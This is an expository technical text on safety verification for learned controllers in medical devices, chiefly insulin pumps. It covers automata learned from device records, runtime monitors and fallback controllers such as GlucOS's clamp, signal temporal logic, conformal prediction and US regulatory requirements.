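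Even these modest figures may be optimistic. The researchers made about 28 images per class from each snack, and they do not report keeping each snack's images together in either the training or the test data. If they split them, the network was tested on snacks it had partly been trained on. A day contains nine or ten periods of this length, so a detector that was right 64 per cent of the time in both classes would raise about three false alarms a day and miss more than a third of snacks. The neural network in Mosquera-Lopez and colleagues' randomized trial did much better but still missed about one meal in six.

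In a powered prosthetic leg, a mismatch between the wearer's activity and the mode the device has selected can matter within a single step. If the device distinguishes five activities, there are 25 combinations of activity and mode, and 20 of them are mismatches. The proof has to show that the torque stays within safe limits in every combination the classifier can produce, for as long as the error can last. The wrong knee stiffness may have no effect while the foot is in the air, but cause a fall if it persists until the leg takes the wearer's weight.

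### When the user is wrong about the mode

The user's belief about the mode can be wrong too. Someone who thinks the pump is in automatic mode when it has dropped back to manual will leave high glucose uncorrected. Someone who makes the opposite mistake may inject a correction dose with a pen while the pump is also correcting. The pump has no record of the injection, so its count of pending insulin is too low. A model that includes these cases needs variables for the device, the body and the mode the user believes the device is in.

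Lamrani (2020) argues in *Operational Safety Verification of AI-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* that medical devices carry the same risk as the Boeing 737 Max 8 when the design, the operator's understanding and the actual behaviour differ. The aircraft had an automatic system, MCAS, that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated too steep an angle. The pilots lacked crucial information about how it worked, and two aircraft crashed after sensor failures.

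### Learning the automaton from a device in use

If the official model may be wrong, engineers can try to build a new one from the device's own records. Lamrani, Banerjee and Gupta, in *Toward Operational Safety Verification Via Hybrid Automata Mining Using I/O Traces*, do this in five steps:

1. Slide two neighbouring time windows along the data and mark the moments when their contents differ sharply. These are possible mode changes.
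2. Group the changes that look alike.
3. For each group, fit a rule for the insulin rate after the change and a guard for when it happens.
4. For each mode, fit differential equations to the data by regression.
5. Compute the reachable sets of the learned automaton and of the manufacturer's, and compare both with the unsafe states.

Lamrani and colleagues count the device as safe if the learned set contains the manufacturer's set and avoids the unsafe states. They count it as unsafe if the learned set overlaps the unsafe states by more than the method's error. If the overlap is smaller, or the learned set covers only part of the manufacturer's, the result is inconclusive and more data may be needed.

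The test used glucose readings and meal records from a collaboration with the Mayo Clinic. No sensor measures the insulin in blood and tissue, so the UVA/Padova simulator generated those signals for one patient. The method found the three expected modes, and the two reachable sets almost coincided. This shows that the method can recover a known automaton, but it is much weaker evidence about a real body because half of the data came from a simulator's equations.

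The published rule for the middle mode also needs checking. It sets the insulin rate at 0.5·G + 44.75, while the other modes deliver 5 and 50. With the guards in Lamrani's dissertation, the middle mode applies from about 118 to 177 mg/dL, so the pump would deliver 104 to 133 there and only 50 at higher glucose. A minus sign would give 14 to 44, which falls between the rates of the other two modes. The plus sign is probably a misprint, but a verification tool would accept the formula as written.

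Lamrani then used three months of records from 60 people with a commercial pump, the Medtronic MiniMed 670G. Without a reference model, the method produced six candidate automata, each with two to seven modes. The best had two modes, and its insulin rates on five test days typically differed from the recorded rates by 0.00008 units per hour.

Learning those two modes from such data has limits. The pump enters the second mode when the user announces carbohydrate, so the learned guard depends on the announcement, and the automaton stays in its first mode after an unannounced meal. The method also ignores any mode change with fewer than ten examples, so it can't learn a rare one, even if it is dangerous.

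Lamrani built a model from the official description of the pump, and it matched the pump's early records but not the later ones. A possible reason is that the pump retunes itself periodically. Lamrani found no mention of this in the FDA certification documents but did find a self-tuning method in one of the manufacturer's patents. By trying controller settings over a wide range, Lamrani reproduced 200 minutes of one user's record. Such a flexible adjustment could also make many wrong explanations fit, and Lamrani says the result needs further investigation. The mismatch is still Lamrani's most useful result, because a proof about the original settings would no longer have applied to the pump.

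Yang, Mo and Xiang (2023), in *A Data-Driven Hybrid Automaton Framework to Modeling Complex Dynamical Systems*, learn an automaton by dividing the state space into boxes and training a small neural network for each, so that a tool computing reachable sets only has to handle small networks. The borders between boxes are the guards. On a mathematical example, the approach reduced the computation needed for reachability analysis without loss of accuracy. However, it requires measurements of every state variable, and an insulin pump measures only one of thirteen.

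### Learned models of individual patients

Roquemen-Echeverri and colleagues built a learned patient model in two parts, rather than only fitting constants. The first part describes an average patient with ten small networks, one for each variable, trained on 60 per cent of 323,400 simulated days. The second part is a larger network for each person, which uses heart rate, sleep, the time of day and the first part's variables to correct the modelled rate of glucose change.

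The researchers checked the first part with the two-copy method that Kushner, Sankaranarayanan and Breton used for glucose predictors. Each network's output had to rise or fall with each input as the known equations require. Two of the ten networks met every requirement, and the others had tiny violations, at most 0.02 mg/dL for glucose.

The personal networks were not checked, although they also receive the variables for insulin's action. If more insulin lowers glucose by 1 mg/dL per minute in the average model but raises it by 1.2 in the personal correction, the combined model wrongly predicts that more insulin raises glucose by 0.2 mg/dL per minute. Checking the sum of the two networks looks feasible, because the average model's glucose network has 248 hidden units and the personal network has 224, and current verifiers handle networks of that size.

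On average, the combined models matched the 394 people well, with 75.1 per cent of time in range against 74.4 in reality, and 2.5 per cent of time below 70 against 3.0. They were less accurate around exercise and meals, where a safety proof would most need them to be accurate. Simulated time below 70 was 2.7 per cent around exercise, against 3.8 in reality, and 1.9 per cent around meals, against 3.4. Both results failed the researchers' equivalence test, which allowed a difference of one percentage point. The paper reports a pass for sleep, although the printed averages of 3.7 and 2.6 per cent differ by more than one point.

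Individual forecasts were much less accurate than these averages suggest. The typical error was 27 mg/dL after 30 minutes and 54 after two hours.

### What a proof about a learned model is worth

Taken alone, a proof about a learned model establishes only that the fitted equations are safe. The best reply to this objection is to add the model's error to the proof. If the learned rate of change is f̂ and the true rate never differs from it by more than ε, a tool can verify

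dx/dt = f̂(x, u) + w, for every w with |w| ≤ ε

The reachable set then contains the real patient's behaviour even though f̂ is wrong. However, ε is hard to find because it must bound the model's maximum error, even in states the patient has never visited, and a typical error is only an average. An engineer can extend a bound from recorded states to nearby ones by assuming a limit on how sharply the body's response changes, but no record contains many examples of the most dangerous states.

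The bound may also be too wide to use. If the two-hour errors of the learned patient models were normally distributed around zero, an interval covering 95 per cent of them would extend about 106 mg/dL in each direction, and the whole target range is only 110 mg/dL wide. To keep the true value above 70 mg/dL, the forecast would have to stay above 176 mg/dL.

The other half of the reply is continual re-checking, in which the engineer periodically learns a new model from recent data and repeats the proof. This can reveal drift or a change in the pump, as it did with the 670G. Lamrani and colleagues leave open how often to do this. Re-checking finds a change only after it has happened, so the device needs protection in the meantime, such as a runtime monitor. With both additions, a learned model can be a better basis for a proof than an official model that nobody has compared with the device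 since its approval.

### Choosing the safety limits

A patient can also be at risk if the proof establishes the wrong property. The simplest specification is that glucose never leaves 70 to 180 mg/dL, but according to Kushner and colleagues, no current algorithm can meet it. They recommend stating limits together with a usage scenario. In one of their examples, the first meal comes within an hour of the start and contains 50 to 150 grams of carbohydrate, the second comes three to five hours after the start and contains at most 40 grams, and each bolus comes within 15 minutes of its meal. A guarantee for this scenario doesn't cover someone who eats 60 grams at the second meal. People may also change how they eat once they have the device.

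The lower limit needs a duration as well as a level. Ten minutes at 66 mg/dL and four hours at 66 have the same lowest value, so a specification based on the minimum treats them alike. Multiplying depth by time creates a different problem, because six hours at 65 then counts the same as one hour at 40, which is far more dangerous. A more useful specification has two parts:

- Glucose never falls below 54 mg/dL, a level that clinicians treat as serious.
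- Glucose is at least 70 mg/dL at some moment in every 15-minute period.

This still allows glucose to spend 14 minutes below 70, then one minute above, and to repeat that pattern all night. Preventing that requires a third condition that limits the total time below 70, and the verifier then has to track a clock that runs only while glucose is low.

Even a formula that combines all glucose levels contains a judgement about harm. Roquemen-Echeverri and colleagues based some of their training penalties on a risk function by Kovatchev, which assigns a risk score of 7.8 to 70 mg/dL and 22.4 to 250 mg/dL. It scores 50 mg/dL about the same as 250. That may be reasonable for judging a month of diabetes control, but a glucose level of 50 can become an emergency within minutes.

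Some specifications don't need a patient model. Kushner and colleagues give the example that whenever glucose is at or below 70, the pump must deliver no insulin until glucose has stayed above 70 for ten minutes. If the rule refers to the sensor reading, it constrains only the pump's software, so errors in a patient model can't invalidate the proof. But the guarantee is weaker, because a pump can obey the rule while its user has a seizure from insulin it delivered an hour earlier.

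Safety limits also depend on the mode. Exercise strengthens the effect of pending insulin, so a glucose level of 120 mg/dL with 0.8 units pending can be safe at rest but too low before a run. The minimum glucose limit therefore has to be higher before exercise and apply early enough for the controller to reduce insulin in advance.

A safety limit for exercise has to refer to what the patient's body is doing, including exercise the user forgot to announce. If "exercise mode" means the pump's mode, a pump that never enters it satisfies the specification "In exercise mode, glucose stays above 90", even if the patient's glucose falls below 90 during exercise.

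## Runtime monitors and fallback controllers

A runtime monitor is a program that checks each action a learned controller proposes and switches to a simpler trusted controller, called the fallback, when the check fails. With this design, engineers do not need to prove in advance that the learned controller always chooses safe actions. The safety argument depends on the monitor and the fallback, which can be small enough to verify however large or opaque the learned controller is.

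### Simplex and shielding

The Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha described in 2001, consists of an advanced controller, a simple fallback and a decision module that chooses which of them controls the plant. A shield is similar but changes only the unsafe action. For example, it might cut a proposed dose of 2 units to 0.8 and leave the learned controller in charge.

Both designs need a set R of recoverable states, from which the fallback can still keep the patient safe. The proof has to establish two conditions:

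1. From every state in R, the fallback keeps the patient safe for as long as it is in control.
2. The monitor accepts a proposed action only if every state that could follow before the next check is safe and also in R.

If the device starts in R, the patient stays safe by the same induction as for an invariant. The second condition ensures that the monitor switches to the fallback controller early enough. A monitor that tested only the current state would violate this condition. For example, a patient at 120 mg/dL with no insulin pending is in R, but a four-unit dose would take them out of R, and no later check could undo the dose.

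The proof doesn't depend on the network's weights, so it still holds after retraining. It also covers a network that keeps learning from its wearer, which no proof about a fixed network can do. The Neural Simplex Architecture uses this property to retrain the network after the monitor has rejected a proposal, and can later return control to it. Its backup controller for insulin delivery stops the infusion. However, both conditions still depend on the patient's future state, so the proof needs a patient model and inherits that model's errors.

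### How much active insulin a monitor can allow

Suspending the pump is the obvious fallback for insulin, but it works slowly. Take a person whose glucose falls by 50 mg/dL per unit and who needs one unit of basal insulin an hour. Let G be glucose and p the insulin pending beyond the basal supply. The invariant for the two-unit dosing network, G − 50·p ≥ 70, gives the limit

p ≤ (G − 70)/50

This rule is stricter than necessary. The liver keeps releasing glucose, which raises the level by about 50 mg/dL an hour in this person once basal insulin is missing. But the basal insulin already under the skin goes on acting for a while. Suppose, in round numbers, that it covers the liver's output for one more hour, and that the extra insulin p acts evenly over three hours. Glucose then falls by 50·p/3 in the first hour and changes by 50 − 50·p/3 in each of the next two. Its lowest value is

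G − 50·p/3 if p is at most 3, and G − 50·(p − 2) if p is larger.

The table shows the most pending insulin that keeps glucose at or above 70 mg/dL. The middle column applies the strict rule to exercise that increases the drop in glucose from one unit of insulin to 75 mg/dL.

| Glucose | Strict rule at rest | Strict rule during exercise | At rest, counting the suspended basal insulin |
|---|---|---|---|
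| 80 mg/dL | 0.2 units | 0.13 units | 0.6 units |
| 120 mg/dL | 1.0 units | 0.67 units | 3.0 units |
| 170 mg/dL | 2.0 units | 1.33 units | 4.0 units |
| 220 mg/dL | 3.0 units | 2.0 units | 5.0 units |

The timing of the suspension makes a large difference. Suppose glucose is 180 mg/dL, three extra units of insulin have yet to act, and no meal is coming. If the monitor suspends the pump at once, glucose falls to 130, stays there for two hours and then rises. If it suspends the pump only when glucose reaches 80, two hours later, one extra unit has yet to act. The basal insulin already under the skin offsets the liver's glucose output for another hour, and glucose falls to 30.

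Counting the suspended basal insulin triples the allowance at 120 mg/dL, but this relies on the liver's glucose output, which alcohol can reduce for hours. A verified monitor should either use the strict rule or account for the lowest liver output in its proof. It also has to allow for sensor error. With an error of up to 10 mg/dL, a reading of 120 permits 0.8 units under the strict rule instead of 1.0. The limit applies to pending insulin plus the proposed dose, so at a true glucose of 170 with 1.2 units pending, the strict rule permits another 0.8 units.

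### Rules in signal temporal logic

Signal temporal logic (STL) is a notation for requirements on quantities that change over time. *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (2025) lists its main operators, which include □ for "always" and ◇ for "eventually", each with a time interval. For periods that start in the next 15 minutes, the earlier requirement that glucose be at least 70 mg/dL at some moment in every 15-minute period becomes

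φ = □[0,15] ◇[0,15] (G ≥ 70)

The □ covers every starting moment, and the ◇ covers the 15 minutes that follow it.

An STL formula also has a robustness value, which measures the margin by which a recorded trace satisfies or violates it. For G ≥ 70, the value at each moment is G − 70. The operator ◇ takes the largest value in its interval, and □ takes the smallest. The trace satisfies the formula if the result is positive and violates it if the result is negative.

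| Minute | Reading (mg/dL) | G − 70 | Largest value in the next 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84 | 14 | 14 |
| 5 | 75 | 5 | 5 |
| 10 | 68 | −2 | 3 |
| 15 | 64 | −6 | 10 |
| 20 | 66 | −4 | – |
| 25 | 73 | 3 | – |
| 30 | 80 | 10 | – |

The smallest number in the last column is 3, so the trace satisfies φ with a robustness of 3. The simpler rule that glucose is never below 70 has a robustness of −6 on the same trace. If each reading can be wrong by up to 10 mg/dL, the robustness can also be wrong by up to 10. A robustness of 3 therefore does not show that the patient's true glucose satisfied φ.

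A monitor in a running device doesn't have the later readings, so at minute 15 it can only bound the final robustness between −6 and 14. *Cumulative-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (2025) computes such intervals for rules about total time, which are awkward to express in ordinary STL. In its artificial pancreas example, glucose must be below 70 for less than 4 per cent of 24 hours, above 180 for less than 25 per cent, and in range for at least 70 per cent. A day has 288 readings, so the twelfth low one breaks the first rule. If few readings have been low, the interval for that rule becomes entirely positive late in the day, because too few readings remain to break it.

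Rules can also depend on the mode. Suppose the minimum is 70 at rest and 90 during exercise, and let d be the proposed dose:

- At rest, p + d ≤ (G − 70)/50.
- During exercise, p + d ≤ (G − 90)/75.

At a glucose level of 150 mg/dL, the limit on pending insulin is 1.6 units in normal mode and 0.8 units in exercise mode. If a user with 1.4 units pending presses the exercise button, the pending insulin immediately exceeds the new limit.

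### How GlucOS confines a learned model

*GlucOS* uses these ideas in a working insulin system, an iPhone app connected to a commercial sensor and pump. Every five minutes, two programs each propose a delivery rate for the next 30 minutes. One is a predictive model, which can be any algorithm; the researchers used a deep neural network that anticipates meals, based on Mosquera-Lopez and colleagues' work. The other is the "reactive safe model", a proportional-integral-derivative controller that uses only measured glucose and recorded insulin doses.

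A third program, the clamp, adds up the difference between the predictive model's doses and the reactive model's over the past three hours. If the total is within its limits, the predictive model's rate goes to the pump. Otherwise the clamp adjusts the rate to stay within them. The predictive model may give up to three hours' worth of basal insulin in advance. The researchers reason that all correct algorithms give about the same total insulin over a long enough period, so a good prediction changes only the timing. If the expected meal never comes, glucose from the liver will use up the extra insulin over the next three hours.

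That reasoning gives the right insulin total, but it does not prove that glucose stays above 70 mg/dL. For the person in the table, the limit is three units. If the pump's maximum rate allowed all three at once at 110 mg/dL, glucose would dip to 60 in the simple model even if the pump then stopped. GlucOS reduces this danger with another rule, which sets the basal rate to zero when current or predicted glucose reaches a shut-off level.

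The researchers verified four parts of the software: single-dose delivery, basal insulin delivery, the clamp, and a check on the patient's response to insulin. They used Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. The app is written in Swift, and no automatic translator from Swift to Dafny exists, so they translated the code line by line and wrote matching tests for both versions. They proved 31 conditions on eight functions, for example that automatic boluses are at least 4.2 minutes apart.

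This work uncovered nine bugs, mostly in code that looked harmless, such as user settings. Seven involved invalid commands, such as negative doses or a basal dose lasting zero seconds, and none was in the core dosing algorithms. The proofs show that the clamp computes what its designers intended, but not that the reactive model keeps a patient safe, which is the first of the two Simplex conditions. That condition still depends on clinical experience with similar controllers.

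### Checking the body's response

GlucOS also checks the patient's response to insulin, to deal with changes in the body. It calculates how much glucose should have changed over the past 30 minutes, given the insulin delivered, and compares this with the change measured by the sensor. If glucose has fallen by at least 30 mg/dL more than expected, insulin delivery stops. Delivery resumes if the mismatch disappears within two hours. Otherwise, the app alerts the user and switches to manual dosing. The researchers call the condition being checked a "biological invariant", but it isn't guaranteed to stay true, so the usual term is a runtime check.

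The published formula contains an error. With S as the effect of one unit and B as the basal rate, it gives the expected change over a time Δt as

S·(B·Δt − change in pending insulin + insulin delivered)

The formula should give zero for a person whose basal insulin balances the liver's glucose output. With S = 50, B = 1 unit an hour and a window of half an hour, it gives 50·(0.5 − 0 + 0.5) = 50 mg/dL. The app is very unlikely to work this way, because the check would fail almost constantly. The mistake is probably in the printed equation, but the same equation appears in the derivation of the condition that the researchers verified, so it is worth checking against the code.

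The allowance for sensor error causes a different problem. To catch every dangerous fall, the check multiplies the later reading by 0.9 and the earlier one by 1.1. If both readings are 200 mg/dL, it calculates a fall of 40 mg/dL, which exceeds the threshold of 30. Taken literally, the check would stop insulin for someone whose glucose is steadily high and who needs it.

### Results from simulation and daily use

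The researchers tested the clamp on 21 virtual patients, first with the normal network and then with one that deliberately gave ten times the dose:

| Controller | Average time at 70–180 mg/dL |
|---|---|
| Reactive model alone | 82.48% |
| Network alone | 88.44% |
| Network with clamp | 86.84% |
| Tenfold doses without clamp | 0% |
| Tenfold doses with clamp | 78.22% |

The clamp barely worsens glucose control when the network is good, and it prevents disastrous control when the network is malicious. Still, a time in range of 78.22 per cent does not rule out dangerous lows, because the measure counts an hour at 50 mg/dL the same as an hour at 200. These tests also left out the check on the body's response, because the simulator could not represent sudden changes in the body.

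One person, called Bob in the paper, has used the full system. UC Davis Health (2025) identifies him as Samuel King, one of the researchers. He began with the reactive model in November 2023 and switched to the network at the end of January 2024. In the one week reported, his time in range was 97.2 per cent, up from 96.3, and his time below 70 fell from 0.67 per cent to zero. The two models gave the same command 33.0 per cent of the time. The pump received the network's command 39.9 per cent of the time and the reactive model's the remaining 27.1 per cent. Because the clamp affected more than a quarter of the decisions, the week's results are evidence about the network and clamp together, not the network alone.

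Over 90 days, the check on the body's response failed about 1,600 times, or 9.0 per cent of the time by the researchers' count. In 49 episodes it failed for at least half an hour, but even the longest, at 65 minutes, was too short to force a change to manual dosing. The researchers examined one week closely and attributed all five of its episodes to exercise. King's glucose is unusually well controlled, so these figures are little evidence of how the check behaves at high glucose.

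Six students used only the app's warnings for two months. The app fits a straight line to the last 20 minutes of readings and extends it by 15 minutes. Average time with glucose below 70 mg/dL fell from 2.7 to 1.6 per cent, though the study had no control group. A user who receives a warning can eat sugar to raise glucose, whereas the pump has no way to raise it.

By July 2025, King had replaced the network with a rule-based model. His group has since studied how to update insulin software safely. In *A Principled Framework for Safe Algorithm Updates in Automated Insulin Delivery Systems*, Screven, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe rewriting the dosing algorithm of Trio, an open-source app, in another programming language and running the old and new versions side by side on data from eight users. The two versions' counts of pending insulin disagreed in 0.43 per cent of calculations. They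 disagreed by a clinically meaningful amount in 0.03 per cent, or about once in 12 days at one calculation every five minutes. A bug in the old version, which sometimes dropped pump events from its count, caused 99.7 per cent of the differences.

A monitor that relied on such a count could approve a dose it should reject. Correcting the count is also risky, because users may have tuned their settings to compensate for the error. Screven and colleagues recommend correcting factual errors like this one immediately, but phasing in changes to estimates such as insulin sensitivity. In their tests on 30 virtual patients, at least 99 per cent of paired glucose values from the old and new versions differed by a clinically acceptable amount. These tests are good evidence that the update is safe in ordinary use, but they do not prove it.

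### Monitors that use trends and pending insulin

The same command can be safe or dangerous depending on the patient's state. Zhou, Ahmed and colleagues (2021), in *Data-driven Design of Context-aware Monitors for Hazard Prediction in Artificial Pancreas Systems*, wrote twelve STL rules that combine glucose, pending insulin and the trends in both. One of them is

□ (G below target, G falling, p falling and p > β → do not increase insulin)

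Another forbids stopping insulin when glucose is above target and little is pending. Such a monitor guards against harmful caution as well as overdose.

A clinician can write the form of a rule but may not know the right threshold β for a particular patient. Zhou and colleagues fitted the thresholds to simulations in which they corrupted the controller by setting variables to zero, freezing them, pushing them to their limits, or adding errors. They simulated 882 faults for each of 20 virtual patients, which adds up to about 25 years of simulated time.

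The fitted monitor's F1 score, which combines missed hazards and false alarms in one number, was up to 1.4 times that of the comparison monitors, which included fixed clinical rules, a predictive model and neural networks. When the fitted monitor also corrected the controller's commands, it prevented 54 per cent of hazards in simulations that left out meals and exercise and assumed the sensor data were sound.

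The F1 score is also a poor measure of whether a warning comes in time. It counts an alarm as correct if a hazard follows within a set window. With a 15-minute window, an alarm 15 minutes before hypoglycaemia would count as correct, but suspending insulin takes about an hour to help in the simple model. Zhou and colleagues therefore also define a reaction time, from the alarm to the hazard, and an average risk, which includes new hazards that unnecessary corrections create. Their own correction responded to predicted high glucose by giving a fixed maximum dose of insulin, so a false alarm could cause hypoglycaemia. A cautious design would let the monitor withhold insulin but not add it.

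The group later released a platform on which others can repeat such experiments, described in *Design and Validation of an Open-Source Closed-Loop Testbed for Artificial Pancreas Systems* (Zhou, Ren and Kouzel, 2022). It combines two controllers and two patient simulators with a program that imitates faults from recalls and adverse-event reports. In simulation, the controllers kept glucose in the safe region 93.49 and 79.46 per cent of the time. In a six-month clinical trial with 168 patients, the figure was 66.18 per cent. Real patients face disturbances that the simulations leave out, so this difference does not show that the simulated controllers are better. The platform is more useful for comparing monitors on identical faults, such as a failed infusion set, where glucose keeps rising although the pump delivers more insulin.

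### Predictions with a statistical guarantee

Because suspension is slow, a useful monitor has to predict glucose, and its predictions will sometimes be wrong. Conformal prediction turns past errors into a safety margin. Suppose a model predicts the lowest glucose in the next two hours:

1. Collect 99 past cases that played no part in training the model.
2. In each case, subtract the actual lowest glucose from the predicted one.
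3. Sort the 99 differences and take the 95th smallest, say 22 mg/dL.
4. Subtract 22 from every new prediction, and switch to the fallback if the result is below 70.

In a new case, there is at least a 95 per cent probability that the actual lowest glucose will be at or above the reduced prediction. This holds for any predictor, though a poor one needs a larger margin. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction for Signal Temporal Logic Inference*, build the method into training so that a program can learn readable STL rules with this kind of guarantee.

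The guarantee assumes that the new case is exchangeable with the 99 old ones, meaning that every ordering of the 100 cases is equally likely. A fever, a new diet or a new type of insulin can break this assumption. The monitor can also break it, because its interventions change which situations arise. Overlapping stretches of one person's data are much less informative than separate cases.

The 95 per cent is also an average over all situations. If exercise makes up a tenth of cases, the bound could hold 99 per cent of the time at rest but only 59 per cent during exercise. *Conformal Predictive Monitoring for Multi-Modal Scenarios* (2025) covers predictive monitoring of systems that can follow several modes. A designer can calculate a separate margin for each mode, but a 95 per cent guarantee requires at least 19 cases per mode. The device must also identify the current mode, and it will apply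 the margin for rest if a user forgets to announce a run.

*Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* covers adaptive conformal prediction, which widens the margin after each miss and narrows it after each success, so that the long-run share of misses approaches the target even if conditions change. Misses may still cluster in the first days of an illness.

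Small risks add up over time. If each five-minute step independently had a 99.9 per cent chance of being safe, the chance of at least one failure in a day would be 25 per cent. *Myopically Verifiable Probabilistic Certificates for Safe Control and Learning* (Wang, Jing and colleagues, 2024) addresses this by calculating in advance the probability of staying safe over a long period from each state. The controller then only has to choose actions that keep this probability high enough at each step. The method needs a known probabilistic model of the plant and an accurate measurement of its state, and an insulin pump has neither.

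Simulation can also estimate such probabilities directly. In an insulin pump example, *SENTIL* (2026), a tool for checking probabilistic rules, simulated 1,000 days with varied physiology and sensor noise in 4.3 minutes. A run that long would barely fit between two sensor readings, and the developers present the tool as a design-stage check.

### Computing reachable sets during operation

A proof made in advance has to cover every state a patient might be in. A monitor on a running device can start from the patient's current state, so it has far fewer states to analyse. Yang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Case Study*, tested this approach on a simulated wheeled robot controlled by a neural network that had been trained without obstacles. Every 0.2 seconds, POLAR-Express computed the set of positions the robot could reach under the network's control over the next ten steps. If that set touched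 an obstacle, an avoidance controller took over until the network's reachable set was clear again.

The robot avoided the obstacles, but a longer lookahead made it more cautious. The avoidance controller was in control 27.0 per cent of the time with a ten-step lookahead and 32.5 per cent with a thirty-step lookahead, and the longer computations could miss the 0.2-second deadline. Yang and colleagues assumed but did not prove that the avoidance controller is safe, and they acknowledge that it could lead the robot into states from which the network cannot recover.

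An insulin pump has 300 seconds between readings in which to complete an analysis covering the next several hours. Chen and colleagues' proof for the five-level controller, which covered 12 hours, took about four to five minutes on a computer and would take longer on a phone. The monitor's task is easier in one respect, because it only has to analyse the proposed dose followed by suspension, so the calculation doesn't have to include the network. The starting set is harder to handle, because a pump measures only one of the thirteen variables in the detailed patient model. Many present states therefore fit the same readings, and the analysis has to include them all.

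### Safe states in different devices

Suspending a pump for an hour is usually harmless, but no single setting for a prosthetic knee is safe throughout a step. Cutting power in mid-step can make the knee buckle under the wearer's weight. Locking the knee would prevent that, but if it is locked while the leg swings forward, the toe can catch and trip the wearer.

The fallback controller for a prosthetic leg needs modes of its own. It might hold the knee stiff while a force sensor shows weight on the foot, release it for the swing, and finally bring the wearer to a stop. A step on one leg lasts about 0.6 seconds, so a monitor that takes 100 readings a second could switch to the fallback at any of about 60 points in the step. The proof has to cover a switch at every one of these points, including the jump in torque when the fallback takes over.

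| Device | What can happen if it switches off | A safer fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Insulin pump | Pending insulin keeps acting, and ketoacidosis may follow after many hours without delivery | Suspend for a limited time, alert the user, then resume basal insulin |
| Opioid pump | The drug already given keeps acting, and pain returns later | Stop and call a nurse |
| Pacemaker | A patient with no reliable natural rhythm may lose consciousness or die | Pace at a fixed rate |
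| Prosthetic leg | The knee may buckle | Support the wearer until the foot leaves the ground |
| Exoskeleton for paralysed legs | The wearer may collapse | Complete the step and hold a stable stance |
| Brain stimulator | Symptoms may return quickly | Hold the current at a level the clinician has chosen |

A runtime monitor for a prosthetic leg should be a simple precomputed rule, because it may have only a few hundredths of a second to respond, although the leg can reverse its torque at once. A drug pump cannot remove a dose it has delivered, but its monitor has minutes to calculate, so it can use a long forecast.

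### False alarms and undertreatment

Dangerous events are rare, so even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms. If a pump makes 2,016 checks a week, one real hazard occurs in that time, and the monitor wrongly flags 1 per cent of checks, the user gets about 20 false alarms for every real one. Users learn to ignore such a device or switch it off.

A monitor can interrupt the user less often by trimming a doubtful dose silently and sending an alert only if the problem persists, as GlucOS does after two hours. Personal alert settings also matter, and five of the six students in the GlucOS study changed the defaults. But a rule that waits for several failed checks in a row delays the response to real danger, and the proof has to include that delay.

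A cautious fallback can harm the patient through undertreatment. For the person in the table, two hours without basal insulin would eventually raise glucose by about 100 mg/dL. An earlier version of the *GlucOS* paper warns that stopping insulin could be dangerous for someone with high glucose and too little insulin yet to take effect. One remedy is a fallback that still treats the patient. GlucOS's reactive model on its own kept virtual patients in range 82.48 per cent of the time, which is tolerable for a few hours. The specification should also limit how long and how often the fallback may withhold insulin. If no action satisfies both the lower and upper glucose limits, the lower limit should take priority.

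### Shared sensors and wrong modes

A monitor offers little protection against a fault it shares with the controller. Suppose the sensor reads 180 mg/dL when the true level is 120. The strict rule then permits 2.2 units of pending insulin when only 1.0 is safe, and glucose can fall to 10 mg/dL. GlucOS's clamp has the same weakness, because the reactive model uses the same sensor and would also raise the dose. A second sensor would help, as would a fixed hourly cap on insulin that doesn't depend on glucose, though the cap must be loose enough to allow the insulin for a large meal.

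The monitor also uses the same estimate of pending insulin as the controller. This estimate is too high if a loose infusion set fails to deliver the full dose, and too low if the user injects extra insulin with a pen. The device therefore needs a way for the user to record pen injections and a rule for responding when glucose keeps rising despite insulin.

A monitor that takes its mode from the controller will also apply the wrong rule after an unannounced run. GlucOS's check on the body's response avoids this problem because it detects unexpected falls in glucose without using a mode label. But it responds only to large, fast changes. In the earlier example of a run with two units pending, exercise lowers glucose by an extra 50 mg/dL. Spread evenly over three hours, that is about 8 mg/dL per half hour, far below the threshold of 30, so the check would not stop the pump and glucose would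 still reach 60.

The safest response is to apply the invariant shared by rest and exercise, G − 75·p ≥ 70, at every check in either mode. At 210 mg/dL it allows 1.87 units instead of 2.8, so it would have cut the 2-unit dose just enough, but glucose would be higher on days without a run.

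## What regulators ask for and what a proof adds

Neither the United States nor the European Union requires makers of closed-loop devices to prove anything mathematically. In *A Survey on the Verification and Validation of Artificial Pancreas Software Systems*, Nazzal, Alalfi and Cordy criticise certification's heavy reliance on clinical trials, which they consider prone to error, and point out that automatic formal tests are common in other fields. A manufacturer can still use a proof to support some of the claims it has to make. Several of these claims cover every input or every combination of settings, which is more than any trial can test.

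### US rules for insulin dosing algorithms

The FDA has a separate category for dosing algorithms that work with connected sensors and pumps, which began with Tandem's Control-IQ in 2019. FDA's *Classification of the Interoperable Automated Glycemic Controller* (2022) sets binding conditions for it, called special controls. The manufacturer must supply:

- clinical data that represent the intended users and the situations they will meet;
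- a study showing that these users can operate the device safely;
- evidence that treatment stays safe when the connection to the sensor or pump fails and when it returns;
- an analysis that traces every hazard to a control and shows that the control works in the final design;
- a plan to collect data after launch and watch for rare adverse events, if the FDA considers it necessary.

The special controls do not mention formal verification and rely mainly on testing to guard against hidden software flaws. But one of them requires the controller to keep operating safely when it receives data outside the specified bounds, which applies to every possible out-of-bounds value. A verifier can cover all of these values at once, rather than only the individual readings a tester might try, such as zero or 9,999.

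A proof also fits naturally into the hazard analysis. Nazzal and colleagues list studies in which researchers modeled an infant dialysis machine already in use and checked the model against safety properties taken from the machine's risk log. That machine had no learned controller, but the same method would suit the mode logic around one.

Manufacturers usually bring new insulin algorithms to the US market by showing that they are substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Innolitics, which analyses FDA summaries, describes one clearance that was based on a comparison with Control-IQ, compliance with the special controls and a clinical study. For a network that imitates a cleared algorithm, a proven limit on the difference between their doses would be useful evidence of equivalence, but it would not replace the clinical data.

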